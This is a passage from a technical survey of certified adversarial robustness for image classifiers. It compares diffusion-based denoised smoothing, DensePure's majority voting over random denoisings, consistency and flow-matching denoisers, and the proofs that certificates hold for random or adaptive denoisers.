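| 2.0 | 26.8 | 25.6 | 46.8 | 46.4 |

Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute the losses to variance. For a given noisy copy, one-shot denoising always gives the same image, while random steps can give a different one each time, which lowers the winning label's share. The one-dimensional example behaves the same way. By this explanation, random steps should do worse at every noise level, but the table shows a clear loss only at σ = 1.0, where the gap of 4.4 points amounts to 11 of the 250 test images. At σ = 1.5 the random draw is slightly ahead. Plausibly, the blur from one-shot denoising reduces accuracy more as the noise grows, which offsets the loss from randomness. My reading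 of the table would be wrong if these small differences reversed on a larger test.

 Voting over several random draws is the obvious remedy for the variance, and *DensePure* is built around it.

### A deterministic sampler with 18 steps

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the fresh noise was to blame for unfaithful images, and tested a sampler without it. They took the deterministic sampler from EDM, a diffusion framework by Karras and colleagues, and started it at the smoothing noise instead of at pure noise. It runs 18 steps on each CIFAR-10 image and needs 35 network calls, because every step except the last makes a second call to correct the first. The table gives the percentage of single denoised images that each off-the-shelf classifier labelled correctly, averaged over five runs:

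| Classifier | Denoiser | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One-shot | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer | One-shot | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| Vision transformer | EDM sampler | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

The multi-step sampler has the highest accuracy in every column, so running many steps does not in itself hurt accuracy. Errors in the network's estimates did not build up enough over 35 calls to cancel the benefit.

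At σ = 1.0, switching from one-shot denoising to the EDM sampler improves the Wide-ResNet by 18 points and the vision transformer by about 3. This shrinks the transformer's lead from 15 points to 0.2, so most of the Wide-ResNet's extra errors came from covariate shift. Each classifier still mislabels about 46% of the sharp images. Since they now fail almost equally often, the remaining errors probably come mostly from lost information and from images that show the wrong class.

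Carlini and colleagues reported no certified accuracy for this sampler, and the averages in the table cannot replace it, because certified radii depend on how the errors are spread over the images. Measuring it would take a lot of compute. Their one-shot pipeline processed 825 CIFAR-10 images a second, so 100,000 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 test images take about 14 days on one GPU. With 35 calls per copy, it could take up to 490 days, depending on how much of the pipeline's time the diffusion model uses.

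Fewer steps might be enough. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) works out how much a deterministic sampler with few steps flattens the variation in its outputs, for features that follow a bell curve across images. Each step covers part of an angle between pure noise and clean data, and shrinks the spread of the feature by the cosine of that part. The paper starts from pure noise, but the same rule applies to a noisy image. If a feature varies across images as much as the noise does, the sampler starts at 45 degrees. Fine detail that varies only a fifth as much starts at about 11 degrees, out of 90. The best possible share of the original spread is then:

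| Steps | Feature as strong as the noise | Feature a fifth as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 20% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 83% |
| 18 | 98% | 95% |

One-shot denoising therefore flattens fine detail far more than large shapes, which matches the blur in the pictures. In this idealized setting, five steps recover most of what 18 steps recover. Real images do not follow bell curves, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many steps a classifier would need.

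### Consistency models

A consistency model produces a sharp image in a single call because it is trained to map every point on a deterministic path to the clean image at the path's end. Li and colleagues use a public CIFAR-10 consistency model, distilled from an EDM diffusion model, as the denoiser in randomized smoothing. They choose the model's training timestep nearest to the smoothing noise and otherwise keep the DDS procedure unchanged.

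They tested it on 500 CIFAR-10 images with N = 10,000 and a vision transformer as the classifier. For each radius they report the best result over the three usual noise levels, in percent:

| Denoiser | Network calls | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, DDPM | 1 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| One-shot, EDM | 1 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| Deterministic path, EDM | several | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
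| Consistency model | 1 | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 1 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

This comparison includes the certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues left out, and it separates the effect of the sampler from that of the network. At radius 1.0, replacing the DDPM network with the EDM network adds 2.8 points, with one-shot denoising in both cases. Following the deterministic path adds another 1.6 points. Across the five radii, the path adds between 0.8 and 2.2 points. Each of these gains is within the error of a 500-image test, though all five are positive. They are also consistent with the small gains for the vision transformer in Carlini's test. The consistency model matches the deterministic path to within a point with a fraction of the computation.

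The figures are comparable only within the table, since at radius 0.5 the one-shot DDPM result is 7.4 points below Carlini's for what should be nearly the same method.

Li and colleagues then fine-tune the consistency model to keep the purified image close in meaning to the original. They add noise to training images at the three usual levels and minimize the LPIPS distance between the denoised image and the original. LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from each image. This fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 33.2% to 35.4%. Fine-tuning on squared pixel distance raised it only to 33.4%, as one might expect, since that objective pulls the model back towards the posterior mean.

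Li and colleagues argue that the method works because its outputs look like real images, but their own measurements give this mixed support. They computed the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) between purified and clean test images, which is 0 for identical sets and in single digits for good CIFAR-10 generators. Before fine-tuning, the FID was 60 at σ = 0.25, 155 at σ = 0.5 and 350 at σ = 1.0, so the outputs at the highest noise level were far from looking like clean images. Squared-distance fine-tuning raised the FID at σ = 0.5 from 155 to 215 but barely changed certified accuracy at any radius, so realism on this measure does not seem to matter much, at least for a vision transformer.

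They also found that the consistency model's outputs were closer on average to the originals than one-shot DDPM outputs. The posterior mean has the smallest possible mean squared distance to the original, so an ideal one-shot denoiser would be very hard to beat here. The result suggests that the DDPM network was some way from ideal, which is consistent with the gain from switching to the EDM network.

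The evidence on larger images is thin. No public consistency model for ImageNet worked without a class label, so Li and colleagues trained one that did, at 64 × 64 pixels, and tested it on 100 images with σ of at most 0.25. Accuracy at radius 0 was 53% with one-shot DDPM, 61% with the consistency model and 69% after fine-tuning. At radius 0.35, the figures were 7%, 13% and 16%. They did not test at 256 × 256, the resolution of the ImageNet diffusion model in DDS, because training a consistency model at that size was beyond their budget.

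### Flow-based denoisers

Many newer image generators use flow matching instead of diffusion. The network learns a velocity v that moves a mixture of noise and image, x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·ε, towards the clean image as t goes from 0 to 1. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) shows that an optimally trained flow model is also an optimal denoiser at every noise level, with the estimate

x̂ = x_t + (1 − t) · v(x_t, t).

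A flow model can therefore replace the diffusion model in DDS. The matching time solves σ = (1 − t)/t. After pixel values are rescaled from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], the usual smoothing noises of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 correspond to t of about 0.67, 0.5 and 0.33. One model call gives the posterior mean, and following the velocity in small steps gives a sharp image, so the choice between one step and several is the same as with diffusion.

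*One Step Is Optimal* (2026) argues for a single call when the aim is to restore an image accurately, in its case a low-dose CT scan, and notes that following the learned flow further need not improve denoising. On natural photographs with noise of 0.1, a network trained directly to denoise did slightly better than one-step flow, by 0.15 to 0.21 decibels. These comparisons measure pixel error, which by definition favours the posterior mean. A classifier trained on sharp images can still do better on the endpoint of the path, as the Wide-ResNet did.

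In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) use flow models to remove adversarial perturbations, and believe they are the first to do so. One variant learns to map attacked images directly to clean ones. The other adds Gaussian noise to the input and runs a pretrained flow forward, adding some fresh noise at each step to make attacks harder. The paper reports accuracy on clean images and under specific attacks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not certified accuracy. The Gaussian variant is closer to DDS, but by default it starts at t = 0.85, which corresponds to noise of about 0.18 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. That is less than the lowest level in the usual certification tests.

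## Voting over several denoisings of the same noisy image

A random multi-step denoiser can produce an image of a cat on one run and a dog on the next, even from the same noisy copy. DensePure runs the denoiser many times on that copy, classifies each result, and keeps the most common label. Xiao and colleagues released the method in 2022 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. Like DDS, it combines a pretrained diffusion model with an off-the-shelf classifier, without further training.

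### How DensePure labels a noisy copy

1. Find the timestep n at which the diffusion model's ᾱ_n is closest to 1/(1 + σ²), and multiply the noisy copy by √ᾱ_n. This is the same matching rule as in DDS.
2. Pick b evenly spaced timesteps from n downwards and take one random reverse step at each, ending at a clean image.
3. Do this K times from the same noisy copy, with fresh randomness each time.
4. Classify the K denoised images.
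5. Return the most common of the K labels.

Xiao and colleagues' released code uses 2σ in place of σ, the same pixel-scale correction as in DDS. For the ImageNet diffusion model at σ = 0.5, n is about 260. With b = 10, the steps start at timesteps 260, 234, 208 and so on down to 26.

The main experiments use K = 40 runs of b = 10 steps each, so denoising one noisy copy takes 400 calls to the diffusion model, compared with one for DDS. With b = 1 or a deterministic sampler, every run would give the same image, so voting would have no effect.

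All five steps together form the base classifier. Certification draws N noisy copies and gets one final label for each. On ImageNet, N = 10,000, so certification counts 10,000 final labels, which come from 400,000 denoised images. The K labels from one noisy copy share the same smoothing noise, so they are not independent, and counting all 400,000 as separate samples would make the confidence bound invalid.

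In the released code, each run denoises every noisy copy once and saves the labels. The next run uses a new random seed for the denoiser but the same seed for the smoothing noise, so it starts from the same noisy copies. After K runs, a separate script takes the vote for each copy, counts the winners, and computes the usual confidence bound. The 100 copies used to select the candidate label go through the same vote.

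### When a vote increases the certified radius

For a given noisy copy, let q be the probability that a single random denoising gets the correct label. Copies in which the smoothing noise hides less of the object have a higher q. Without a vote, the share of correct labels, p_A, is the average of q over noisy copies.

Suppose for now that there are only two possible labels. A vote over an odd number K of denoisings is correct with probability

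v_K(q) = Σ_{j > K/2} C(K, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(K−j),

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the K denoisings. For even K, half the probability of a tie counts as well, because the released code settles ties in favour of whichever label came up first. An even K is therefore no better than K − 1 when there are two labels.

As K grows, v_K(q) goes to 1 if q is above one half and to 0 if it is below. In the limit, p_A is the share of noisy copies with q above one half. Compared with a single denoising, the vote then raises the probability of class A by 1 − q on each copy with q above one half and lowers it by q on each copy with q below. It increases the radius only if the total gain exceeds the total loss.

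Suppose 97% of an image's noisy copies have q = 0.8 and the other 3% have q = 0.3. The average is 0.785, which gives a radius of 0.79σ. A vote over many denoisings moves q close to 1 for the first group, which adds about 0.97 × 0.2 = 0.194 to the average, and close to 0 for the second, which subtracts about 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.009. This raises p_A to about 0.97 and the radius to about 1.88σ.

Now suppose 60% of an image's noisy copies have q = 0.95 and 40% have q = 0.45. The average is 0.75 and the radius is 0.67σ. A large vote adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to p_A from the first group and subtracts 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 from the second, so p_A drops to 0.60 and the radius to 0.25σ.

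The table gives the radius for finite K, ignoring sampling error in the outer count:

| K | 97% of copies at q = 0.8, 3% at q = 0.3 | 60% of copies at q = 0.95, 40% at q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79σ | 0.67σ |
| 10 | 1.68σ | 0.68σ |
| 40 | 1.88σ | 0.54σ |
| 400 | 1.88σ | 0.28σ |
| No limit | 1.88σ | 0.25σ |

A moderate number of votes gets most of the benefit and avoids part of the harm, because the benefit grows faster than the harm as the number of votes increases. With 40 votes, a copy at q = 0.8 gets the wrong label about once in 75,000 times, while a copy at q = 0.45 still gets the right one 26% of the time.

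The benefit of voting also depends on how errors are spread over the noisy copies. Suppose 1% of all denoised images of a cat show a dog. If every noisy copy has q = 0.99, a vote over 40 denoisings removes almost all the errors, and the radius reaches its ceiling of 3.2σ for N = 10,000. If 99% of the copies have q = 1 and 1% have q = 0, the vote changes nothing and the radius stays at about 2.2σ. Voting can therefore correct errors caused by the denoiser's randomness but not those caused by an unlucky draw of smoothing noise.

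With more than two classes, the correct label can win the K-way vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other label. Suppose every noisy copy has q = 0.4 and the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong classes. Without a vote, p_A is 0.4 and the procedure abstains. With K = 40, the correct label wins the vote about 99% of the time, which would certify a radius of about 2.3σ. The outer count still requires p_A above one half, so a plurality is enough only inside the base classifier. Voting this way probably helps more on ImageNet, where a blurry dog could be mistaken for any of dozens of breeds, than on CIFAR-10.

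Using the same computation for more noisy copies would increase the certified radius much less. For the image with 97% of its copies at q = 0.8, N = 10,000 copies without a vote give a radius of about 0.75σ after the allowance for sampling error. Raising N to 400,000 increases this only to 0.78σ, because p_A is still 0.785 and only the bound on it gets tighter. Voting over 40 denoisings of each of 10,000 copies also takes 400,000 denoisings, but gives a radius of about 1.8σ.

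### The best possible guess from a noisy image

If the diffusion model were exact and the classifier perfect on clean images, each random denoising of a noisy copy y would be a draw from the posterior. The classifier would label it c with probability P(c | y), the probability that the original belonged to class c. With a large K, the vote would return the class with the largest P(c | y). No base classifier given only y, with or without a denoiser, can be right more often on average, because if it outputs c, it is correct with probability P(c | y).

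In this ideal case, a large vote is also never worse on average than a single draw, because always choosing the most likely class is at least as accurate as picking a class at random in proportion to its probability.

This is consistent with the example in which a single image's radius shrinks from 0.67σ to 0.25σ. When a noisy copy is 45% likely to be a cat and 55% likely to be a dog, the vote always returns dog. This harms the cat photographs that produce such copies and helps the dog photographs that do, which are slightly more common.

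In the one-dimensional example with clean points at −1 and +1 and σ = 1, voting raises the accuracy of random denoising from 77.5% to about 83% with 10 votes and 83.8% with 40. The limit is 84.1%, which one-shot denoising also reaches when the classifier's boundary is halfway between the points, so in that case voting only recovers the accuracy lost to randomness. If the boundary is at 0.5, the vote still approaches 84.1%, but one-shot denoising does worse. So in the ideal case, DensePure can beat DDS only to the extent that the classifier misclassifies blurry averages.

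The vote also does better than the rule in DensePure's theory. For their robust-region theorem, Xiao and colleagues replace the random denoiser with one that returns the most probable clean image. But the most probable image need not belong to the most probable class. If one cat image has posterior probability 0.2 and eight dog images have 0.1 each, the most probable image is a cat, although the original was a dog with probability 0.8 and a vote over random draws would return dog.

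The ceiling applies to average accuracy but not to certified accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, the best possible guess gives both points a radius of 1.0, so it certifies neither at radius 1.2. A classifier with its boundary at −0.5 is less accurate on average, but it gives +1 a radius of 1.5 and −1 a radius of 0.5, so it certifies half the data at radius 1.2. A base classifier could therefore have higher certified accuracy than the ideal vote at a large radius by giving up accuracy on some images to make its predictions on others nearly unanimous.

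Real diffusion models are not exact, and voting magnifies the effect of their biases on ambiguous copies. Suppose a noisy copy is truly 55% likely to be a cat, but the model generates a cat only 45% of the time. A single draw is right 49.5% of the time, against 50.5% with an exact model. A large vote always returns dog and is right 45% of the time, against 55% with an exact model. The bias therefore lowers the accuracy of a single draw by one percentage point and that of a large vote by ten. A classifier that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of sharp image has a similar effect, because all K votes contain the same mistake.

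An ideal classifier trained directly on noisy images would reach the same ceiling with one call, since it would also return the class with the largest P(c | y). The vote takes many calls, but it needs no training and works for any smoothing noise that the diffusion model covers.

### Certified accuracy with 40 votes and 10 steps

Xiao and colleagues tested DensePure on 500 images from each dataset, with the usual N for each. They also reran DDS with the same diffusion models and classifiers, and their DDS figures differ from the published ones, so the gains below are relative to their own rerun. In each cell, the DDS result is on the left and DensePure's on the right, in percent. For ImageNet:

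| σ | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.0 → 84.0 | 74.0 → 77.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 71.8 → 75.6 | 59.8 → 67.0 | 47.0 → 54.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 64.6 → 67.8 | 57.8 → 61.4 | 49.2 → 55.6 | 40.6 → 50.0 | 31.0 → 42.2 | 19.0 → 25.8 |

DensePure is ahead in every nonzero cell. At σ = 1.0, it gains 3.2 points at radius 0, 11.2 at radius 2 and 6.8 at radius 3. The 11.2-point gain is 56 more images out of 500, well beyond what chance would explain. The gains of 2 to 4 points at small radii are 10 to 19 images and are less certain.

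The pattern fits the analysis of voting. The number of correctly classified images hardly changes, but for many of them the noisy copies agree much more often. At σ = 1.0, 29% of the images that DDS gets right at radius 0 are still certified at radius 3, compared with 38% for DensePure. Xiao and colleagues observe that the margin over DDS grows with the radius. In absolute terms it grows up to radius 2 and then shrinks, while the relative gain is 36% at both radius 2 and radius 3.

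For CIFAR-10:

| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 88.0 → 87.6 | 73.8 → 76.6 | 56.2 → 64.6 | 41.6 → 50.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 74.2 → 73.6 | 62.0 → 65.4 | 50.4 → 55.6 | 40.2 → 46.0 | 31.0 → 37.4 |
| 1.00 | 49.4 → 55.0 | 41.4 → 47.8 | 34.2 → 40.8 | 27.8 → 33.0 | 21.8 → 28.2 |

At the two lower noise levels, voting classifies two or three fewer images correctly than DDS at radius 0, a negligible difference, and improves accuracy only at positive radii. At σ = 1.0, voting improves accuracy by 5 to 7 points at every radius, including 0. This is probably because many images at this noise level have no majority label without a vote, so DDS abstains on them.

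The paper reports an average improvement of 7% on ImageNet, as does the abstract of the version that Xiao and colleagues published at ICLR. This matches the tables, where the gains over DDS with the best σ at each radius are 3.8, 7.2, 7.6, 11.2 and 6.8 points, an average of 7.3. These are percentage points, so the relative improvement is larger.

At radius 3, however, some earlier methods do better than DDS. An ensemble of noise-trained classifiers reaches 21.2% in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, and the best earlier method in Carlini's comparison reaches 23.4%. DensePure's lead over earlier work is therefore 2.4 or 4.6 points, depending on the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble is slightly ahead of DensePure at larger radii, with 52.4% against 50.4% at radius 0.75 and 38.8% against 37.4% at radius 1.0. The rerun of DDS was 7.8 points behind the ensemble at radius 1.0, so voting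 closes most of the gap without any training on noisy images.

### Varying the votes, the steps and the classifier

Xiao and colleagues kept b at 10 and varied the number of votes K on both datasets and at all three noise levels. Certified accuracy increased with K and had nearly levelled off at K = 40, so they chose that value.

The binomial formula gives a reason for the levelling off. With two labels, a vote of 40 is right about 97% of the time on a copy with q = 0.65 and about 90% of the time with q = 0.6. After 40 votes, only copies close to an even split are still undecided, and a larger vote would settle some of them wrongly. A biased diffusion model would also level off, but at a lower accuracy, so the plateau does not show that DensePure has matched the best possible guess.

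They also varied the number of steps b, with and without the vote, using 2 and 5 steps at σ = 0.25 and 1, 2 and 10 at the higher noise levels. More steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but, to their surprise, lowered it without the vote. They guess that extra steps improve the image but also add randomness, so a single denoised image is more likely to end up in the wrong class.

This is probably right, since it agrees with both the one-dimensional example and the loss that Shpilevskiy and colleagues measured for a single random draw at σ = 1.0. With a single label, the randomness hurts more than the sharper image helps. The vote averages out the randomness and keeps the sharpness, so DensePure's gain over DDS depends on both the extra steps and the vote.

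Of the settings that Xiao and colleagues recommend as still useful, K = 10 and b = 2 needs the least computation, with 20 calls to the diffusion model per noisy copy, a twentieth as many as the main setting. DensePure still beat DDS at all three noise levels on ImageNet with these values and two convolutional classifiers, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNet-152. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DensePure performs much better than DDS, but they object to the computation needed to repeat the denoising and propose repeating the classification instead.

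The last ablation swaps the large vision transformers for Wide-ResNets that had no extra training data. At σ = 0.25, the certified accuracies in percent are:

| Dataset | Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDS | 86 | 66 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | DensePure | 90 | 77 | 50 |
| ImageNet | DDS | 73 | 67 | 48 |
| ImageNet | DensePure | 81 | 72 | 61 |

The Wide-ResNet gains more from DensePure than the transformers. On CIFAR-10, the Wide-ResNet gains 11 points at radius 0.25 and 13 at radius 0.75, while the vision transformer gains 2.8 and 8.8 in the main results. On ImageNet, the Wide-ResNet gains 8 points at radius 0, and BEiT gains 3 in the same test. As with the deterministic sampler that Carlini and colleagues tested, part of the gain for weaker classifiers probably comes from the sharper images rather than the vote.

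These figures are less precise than the main results. The ablation reports only whole percentages, and the script that Xiao and colleagues released for merging ImageNet votes covers only 100 images, so the test set was probably that small. Each figure would then have a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The two methods presumably ran on the same images, which would make the differences between them somewhat more reliable. BEiT with DDS gets 77% at radius 0 in this test and 82% in the main one.

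Xiao and colleagues also state that DensePure with a convolutional classifier outperforms DDS with a vision transformer everywhere except at radius 0 on CIFAR-10. Their ImageNet figures contradict this at radius 0.25, where the Wide-ResNet with DensePure certifies 72% and BEiT with DDS certifies 76%. A better denoising procedure makes up for much, but not all, of the difference between the classifiers.

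## What the certificate covers when the denoiser is random

DDS always gives the same label for the same noisy copy, but DensePure may not, since even a vote over 40 random runs can come out differently when repeated. The certified radius is still σΦ⁻¹(p_A) because Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers "any deterministic or random function". The random case needs only one extra step in the proof.

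### Averaging over the denoiser's randomness

F(z, ω) is the label that the base classifier gives a noisy copy z, where ω stands for all the random numbers the classifier itself draws, such as the noise in every reverse step of all K denoisings. We consider one label, say cat, and a perturbation δ.

1. Hold z fixed and average over ω. Let h(z) be the probability that F(z, ω) is cat. This is an ordinary function of the image with values between 0 and 1. For DensePure, h(z) is the chance that the K-way vote returns cat. For DDS, h(z) is always exactly 0 or 1.
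2. Because ω is independent of the smoothing noise ε, the overall probability of cat around the original image x is the average of h(x + ε) over ε. This is p_A.
3. Draw a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and let S be the side that δ points away from. Place the boundary so that a noisy copy of x lands in S with probability p_A.
4. Compare h with a classifier that returns cat exactly on S. Around x, both give cat with probability p_A, so whatever h lacks inside S it makes up outside S. Shifting x by δ changes how likely each noisy copy is. The likelihood grows by at most some factor t inside S, and by more than t outside it. After the shift, what h has outside S therefore counts for at least as much as what it lacks inside.
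5. So cat is at least as likely around x + δ under h as under S. S is the worst case behind the usual radius formula, so cat keeps more than half the probability whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The fourth step only requires h to lie between 0 and 1, so it still holds when h takes fractional values. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) state the result in this more general form. For any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average under Gaussian noise changes by at most d/σ when the image moves by a distance d.

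The theorem uses only the average of h. If h is 0.97 on every noisy copy, the radius is the same as for a deterministic classifier that is right on 97% of copies and wrong on the rest.

For a random denoiser, the certified radius can be smaller than the distance at which the smoothed label changes. In the earlier example with equally common clean points at −1 and +1 and σ = 1, a single random denoising gives the point +1 a certified radius of 0.76. By symmetry, the smoothed label doesn't change until the input reaches 0, a distance of 1.0. The certified radius is smaller because the theorem must also hold for a classifier that switches abruptly at a flat boundary, while h(z) for the random denoiser changes gradually. The deterministic sampler switches abruptly, and its certified radius of 1.0 is exact. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified radius is exact for any two-class linear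 classifier.

### Fresh randomness for every noisy copy

The proof needs ω to be independent of the smoothing noise, and the confidence bound on p_A needs the N labels to be independent of one another. Each noisy copy must therefore get its own new random numbers. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) defines a random classifier as one whose randomness is independent for each input. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, require the base classifier's output not to depend on earlier inputs or outputs. Their counterexample is a classifier that returns 0 for its first million calls and 1 after that. If it were certified at the start with 100,000 samples, every label would be 0 and the certified radius would be 3.8σ, but after the millionth call it would return 1 for every input.

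A programming error could break the condition in a less obvious way, by giving the denoiser the same random numbers that produced the smoothing noise. In the worst case, the denoiser could subtract the noise and recover the original image exactly. All the copies would then get the same label and the image would get the largest possible radius, although the classifier would be as fragile as one with no smoothing.

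Reusing one set of random numbers for all N copies is a subtler mistake. In an extreme case, 40% of random seeds make the denoiser turn every copy into a cat and the other 60% make it turn every copy into a dog. With a fresh seed for each copy, cat has a probability of 0.4, so the smoothed label is dog. With one shared seed, 40% of certification runs would produce only cats and wrongly certify cat with a radius of 3.2σ for N = 10,000.

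Sharing a seed is safe if the seed is chosen in advance and the deployed system also uses it for every prediction. The base classifier is then deterministic, and the certificate applies to that classifier. The K denoisings of a single noisy copy don't need to be independent, because they produce only one counted label. If they were strongly correlated, the vote would help less, but the radius would still be valid.

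### What the certificate leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the smoothed label stays the same near x, whether or not that label is correct. If nearly every denoising of a frog photograph shows a toad, the procedure certifies the label "toad" at a large radius. Certified accuracy is computed against known test labels, so it counts such cases as errors, but a deployed system has no true labels to check against.

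**The denoised image may be unfaithful.** The proof uses only the predicted labels, so a denoiser that replaced every cat with the same stock photograph of a cat would get the same certificate as one that restored each cat perfectly. A large certified radius is therefore not evidence that the denoised images are useful for anything other than classification.

**The system may abstain instead of predicting a label.** The guarantee applies to the label with the highest true probability, but a deployed system estimates that label from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can make the system abstain most of the time by choosing a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius that leaves the winning label's probability just above one half. Even without an attack, their ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies,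 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. In DensePure's main setting, even 100 copies take 40,000 calls to the diffusion model.

Rounding can break the proof, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that checks whether a number could be the rounded result of adding noise to 210/255. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified a radius of 1.26 around that value, although the label was different at 0, about 0.82 away. This problem affects both deterministic and random denoisers. They give a corrected procedure that takes almost no extra computation on ordinary images. For the classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the original ones, so the problem matters mainly when someone has a reason to cheat.

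### The robust region in DensePure's theory

Xiao and colleagues also prove a robustness theorem that does not involve randomized smoothing (*DensePure*, Theorem 3.3). It describes an idealized purifier that takes an attacked image x_a and returns the most probable clean image. The purifier is deterministic and adds no noise to x_a. The parameter σ is only the noise level at which the reverse process starts.

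The purifier prefers a clean image x₀ to another clean image x₀′ when x₀ has the higher posterior density. Taking logarithms of the two densities and rearranging gives

(x_a − x₀) · (x₀′ − x₀) < σ² log(p(x₀)/p(x₀′)) + ‖x₀′ − x₀‖²/2.

For each pair of images, this inequality describes a half-space. If the two images are equally common, the boundary lies halfway between them. If x₀ is more common, the boundary moves towards x₀′, and it moves further as σ grows.

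The inputs that satisfy the inequalities for every clean image x₀′ with a different label from x₀ form a convex set. The purifier returns an image with the same label as x₀ for every input in this set. Each clean image with that label has its own convex set, and the robust region for the label is the union of these sets.

Suppose there are cats at 0 and 1 on a line and a dog at 3, all equally common. The set for the cat at 0 is everything below 1.5, and the set for the cat at 1 is everything below 2, so the robust region is everything below 2. The cat at 0 therefore has a robust radius of 2, rather than the 1.5 that its own set would give. If it is perturbed to 1.8, the purifier returns the cat at 1 instead, but the label is still correct.

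This is why Xiao and colleagues say that the region can be much larger than one built around a single image. However, every certified radius in their experiments comes from randomized smoothing applied to the majority vote. Computing a radius from the region itself would require finding the largest ball inside a union of convex sets, which is typically NP-hard (no efficient general method is known). It would also require the true density of natural images, which nobody has.

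A further theorem is meant to connect the ideal process to a trained diffusion model. It equates the difference between their output distributions with a form of the training loss. However, the formula averages the network's error over typical noisy images. An attacked image need not be typical, so a small training loss does not guarantee a small difference for that image.

#### A common class and a rare one

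Now suppose a common class sits at +1 and a rare class at −1, and the common class is three times as dense. (The theorem assumes a smooth density, so think of each point as a very narrow bump.) With x₀ = +1 and x₀′ = −1, the inequality becomes

x_a > −(σ²/2) · log 3.

| σ | Boundary | Robust radius at +1 | Robust radius at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.55 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 3.2 | none, since −1 is on the wrong side |

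When σ is above about 1.35, as it is at σ = 2, the purifier turns even an unattacked image of the rare class into one of the common class. Xiao and colleagues remark that denser classes tend to have larger robust regions, and in this example the common class's larger region comes at the expense of the rare class.

Randomized smoothing does not prevent this. A very large vote over exact random denoisings would have the same boundary, because each class has only one image here. Smoothing doesn't move that boundary, because it is a single point on the line. At σ = 2, about 73% of the noisy copies of the rare image get the common label, and the procedure certifies that wrong label out to a radius of about 1.2. The certificate is valid because the smoothed label stays the same over that distance.

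### Looking at the image several times

In both DDS and DensePure, the base classifier receives one noisy copy of the image and doesn't use the original again. Shpilevskiy and colleagues' Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (ADDS) uses the original many times during denoising, so there is no single noisy copy z to hold fixed, and the proof by averaging over ω does not apply. Their proof instead uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a random procedure's output reveals about its input.

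*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) gives a second proof that the denoiser may be random. It derives the usual radius from a version of differential privacy that measures privacy by a number μ. A procedure has privacy level μ if using its output to tell two inputs apart is at least as hard as telling a draw from a standard normal distribution apart from a draw from the same distribution with its mean raised by μ. For two images a distance r apart, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives μ = r/σ. Processing the noisy copy further, randomly or not, cannot make the images easier to tell apart, so the radius still holds when the denoiser is random.

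The theory also covers repeated looks. If a procedure looks at the image several times with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the squares of the privacy levels add up, and the whole sequence has the same radius formula as a single look with

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two looks at noise 1.41 are therefore equivalent to one look at noise 1.0 for the certificate. Each look may depend on the results of earlier looks, and Lyu and colleagues prove that this adaptivity does not reduce the radius, provided the noise levels are fixed in advance.

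#### How ADDS spends its budget

1. Start the reverse process from pure noise, which contains no information about the image x.
2. At each step, let the diffusion model estimate the clean image, x̂, and replace the estimate with (1 − s)·x̂ + s·x. The guidance scale s is 0.8 or 0.9 in the experiments.
3. Take a normal random reverse step. Its fresh noise partly hides the contribution of x.
4. Charge each pixel a cost of (s·w)²/v, where w is the weight of the clean-image estimate in that step and v is the variance of the fresh noise at that pixel.
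5. Stop using x before any pixel's total cost exceeds 1/σ².
6. Finish denoising without x, either with more random steps or with one-shot denoising, and classify the result.

DDS uses the whole budget of 1/σ² on its single noisy copy, whereas ADDS spreads it over several steps. The ImageNet diffusion model computes v from the current noisy image, so the amount of budget each step uses is not known beforehand. Shpilevskiy and colleagues therefore use a privacy filter, which allows these amounts to be adaptive as long as their total stays under a limit fixed at the start. Summing the amounts over pixels gives the usual radius for the whole image.

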